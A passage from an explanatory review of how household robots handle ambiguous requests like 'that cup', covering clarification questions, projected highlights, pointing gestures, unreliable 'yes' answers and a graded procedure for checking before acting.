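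When attributes tie, the program uses a ranking from a survey of 1,200 people, who looked at an object and then ranked its features by how memorable and useful they were. Colour came first for cups, text came first for books and drinks, and size came last for everything.

Terashima and colleagues showed people online 120 scenes with an ambiguous request and three versions of the robot's question. A VLM then had to find the target from each answer:

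| Question | Target found | Average rank for ease (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM asks whatever it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| VLM chooses one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
| Program chooses the attribute | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Part of the gain may come from listing the options. For one set of books, the second and third methods both asked which colour the person wanted, but only the third listed the colours, asking "Which book would you like: the red, orange or white one?"

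The method also assumes that every candidate is equally likely, so it ignores where the speaker is pointing. Location isn't one of its attributes, so it has no question that could distinguish two identical white cups. The researchers avoided such cases by choosing scenes in which one attribute could identify the target. Even so, the best questions failed 11.5% of the time, in tests that had none of the noise and movement of a real kitchen.

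Questions also interrupt people. *EgoAsk* (2026) studied how people teach a household robot about their belongings. Participants rated the interruption at 3.20 on average when the robot asked during the task, 2.28 when it asked afterwards and 2.52 when they led the teaching themselves. But when the robot asked the questions, they felt less need to keep track of what it didn't know. A robot can save general questions, such as whose cup is whose, for later, but it has to ask "which cup?" before it acts.

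### Showing the choice

A projector can mark the robot's choice on the table, much like the cursor in Bolt's system. *A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (2018) tested this with 29 people who asked a robot for Lego blocks by colour and shape. The system highlighted the matching blocks with a projector, on a monitor or in a headset. If the blocks looked the same, it put a number next to each, which would also work for two white cups.

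People took about the same time with all three displays, and average error rates were between 1% and 4%. Twenty-five people liked the projector best, partly because they didn't have to look away from the table or wear anything. The study didn't test a robot that pointed or asked a question, so it doesn't show whether highlighting works better than either.

A display may show where something is without showing what will happen next. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC* (2026), 13 of 15 people using augmented reality knew where the robot was in relation to them, compared with 7 of 15 using a mobile screen. Augmented reality didn't reliably help people understand what the robot was doing or predict what it would do. Similarly, a light on a cup could mean the robot will fetch it, fill it or throw it away, so the robot should also say what it plans to do.

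Displays are especially useful for "there", because an outline can show where the robot thinks a place ends. *Bounding Boxes as Goals* (2026) showed people boxes marking where a robot planned to put things on a shelf. People mostly agreed with the boxes, but some disagreed about "left" and "right". The system's boxes excluded the middle of the shelf, while those who disagreed seemed to expect each side to cover exactly half. A spoken check such as "On the left?" would not have revealed this difference.

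### When people misread the robot's pointing

Most robots have no projector, but many have an arm they can point with. Sauppé and Mutlu (2014) programmed a humanoid robot to use rules to point at objects. More recent systems learn to point from recordings of people. In *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents*, Deichler, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how well people understood four of these systems. In virtual reality, 39 people watched a character point at one of three balls and guessed which one. The other two balls were 20 to 40 cm from the target.

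When people judged which ball a system was pointing at, they chose correctly 95.5% of the time with the best system and 45.9% with the worst. Random guessing would score 33.3%, and replaying the closest recording of a real person pointing scored 85.6%. The worst system sometimes pointed at one place and then drifted to another, so some people chose the ball it pointed at first and others chose the ball it pointed at last. A robot should therefore hold its arm still once it is pointing at the object.

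The best system learned to line up its forearm with the target. This fits Herbort and Kunde's advice that robots should aim the arm the way onlookers read it, not along the line from the eye. But even 95.5% may be too high for two white cups that almost touch, since they are much closer together than the balls were. A robot can avoid most of this problem by bringing its hand close enough to almost touch the cup, because the error shrinks as the hand gets closer.

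### When "yes" is wrong

When a robot asks for confirmation, people may say "yes" out of habit or politeness, or because they weren't listening. Similarly, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a listener who lets a conversation continue may have misunderstood, or may only be pretending to understand.

Suppose the two white cups are equally likely to be the one the person meant, and the robot asks about one of them. People always say "yes" if it is the right cup, but they also say "yes" to the wrong cup 20% of the time. After a "yes", the probability that it is the right cup is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. INVIGORATE would treat the answer as certain, and Yang and colleagues' robot, which assumes that 99% of answers are truthful, would raise the probability to 0.99. With that much confidence, either might do something that can't be undone.

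The 20% is only an illustration, and we can't get a real figure from these experiments. In the INVIGORATE trials, an experimenter who knew the target answered the questions, and Yang and colleagues asked participants to answer as consistently as possible. People at home will be less careful, especially after a robot has asked them the same kind of question many times.

A robot can offer a choice, such as "the one on your left or the one on your right?" If the person answers "yes", the robot can tell that something is wrong. This is safer than repeating a yes-or-no question, which probably won't help because someone who agrees by habit will agree again.

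A "no" can also cause trouble if the speaker adds "that one" and points again. The robot then has a new deictic expression to resolve, and if it misjudged the pointing direction the first time, it may make the same error again. But it can now rule out the rejected cup. If it had assigned the white cups probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 and the speaker rejects the first, the probability of the second rises to 0.80 even before the robot processes the new gesture.

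A robot's question can also help if it describes the object. Deichler found that even simple detectors can locate an object once a vague phrase like "that one" is replaced with a full description. If the robot asks about "the white cup on your left" and the speaker says "no, the other one", the robot can infer that the speaker means the white cup on the right. If it asks only "this one?", it has no description to work from.

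A mistake is hardest to notice when the robot's check names the right kind of object but the robot has selected the wrong one. "I'll get the white cup" sounds correct to the speaker whichever white cup the robot takes. INGRESS once asked a question that didn't distinguish between similar cups, and the speaker needed the robot's pointing arm to find the right one. Before speaking, a robot could search the scene for everything that fits its sentence. If it finds two cups, the sentence needs another detail. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) includes an example of a listener's check with that kind of detail: "you mean the small metal thing shaped like an L?".

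### A graded procedure

A robot can choose how to check what someone meant based on how sure it is and how easily someone could undo a mistake. Researchers have tested many of the steps below separately, but none of these studies tested the whole sequence.

| Situation | What the robot does | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sure of the object, and a mistake is easy to undo | Starts at once and says which object it is taking | Tested: asking only when unsure. Inference: the announcement |
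| Unsure, and a feature separates the likeliest objects | Asks about that feature and lists the options | Tested on a robot by Yang and colleagues and online by Terashima and colleagues |
| Unsure, and the objects look alike | Moves its hand close to one and asks "this one?", or projects numbers | Tested: pointing questions and numbers. Inference: moving the hand close |
| No object fits well | Clears things away to look, or asks for a description | Tested: clearing, in *INVIGORATE*. Inference: asking for a description |
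| The speaker says "there" | Shows the outline of the area | Partly tested: people judged previews in *Bounding Boxes as Goals* |
| A mistake would be hard to undo | Shows the object, describes it, and waits for an answer other than "yes" | Inference |
| The robot is already moving | Stops at "no" or "wait", then works out the new target | Inference: stopping first. Partly tested: changing target |

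The last row matters because people naturally interrupt to correct each other. Clark and Krych (2004) cite extensive research showing that speakers and listeners shape what is said together. Zuo and colleagues' trials showed that robots still handle a change of target badly, so a robot should stop before it tries to interpret the correction.

The robot can sometimes start moving before it checks. It can reach for one of the white cups, stop with its hand just above it and ask, "This one, on your left?" The movement also points to the cup, and if the answer is "no", the robot has lost only a few seconds.

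For a more serious action, the check should come just before the step that can't be undone. A robot fetching medicine could bring the bottle, hold it with the label facing the person and ask them to read out the name before it lets go. This works even if the robot has misread the label, as long as the person reads the name off the bottle instead of answering from memory.
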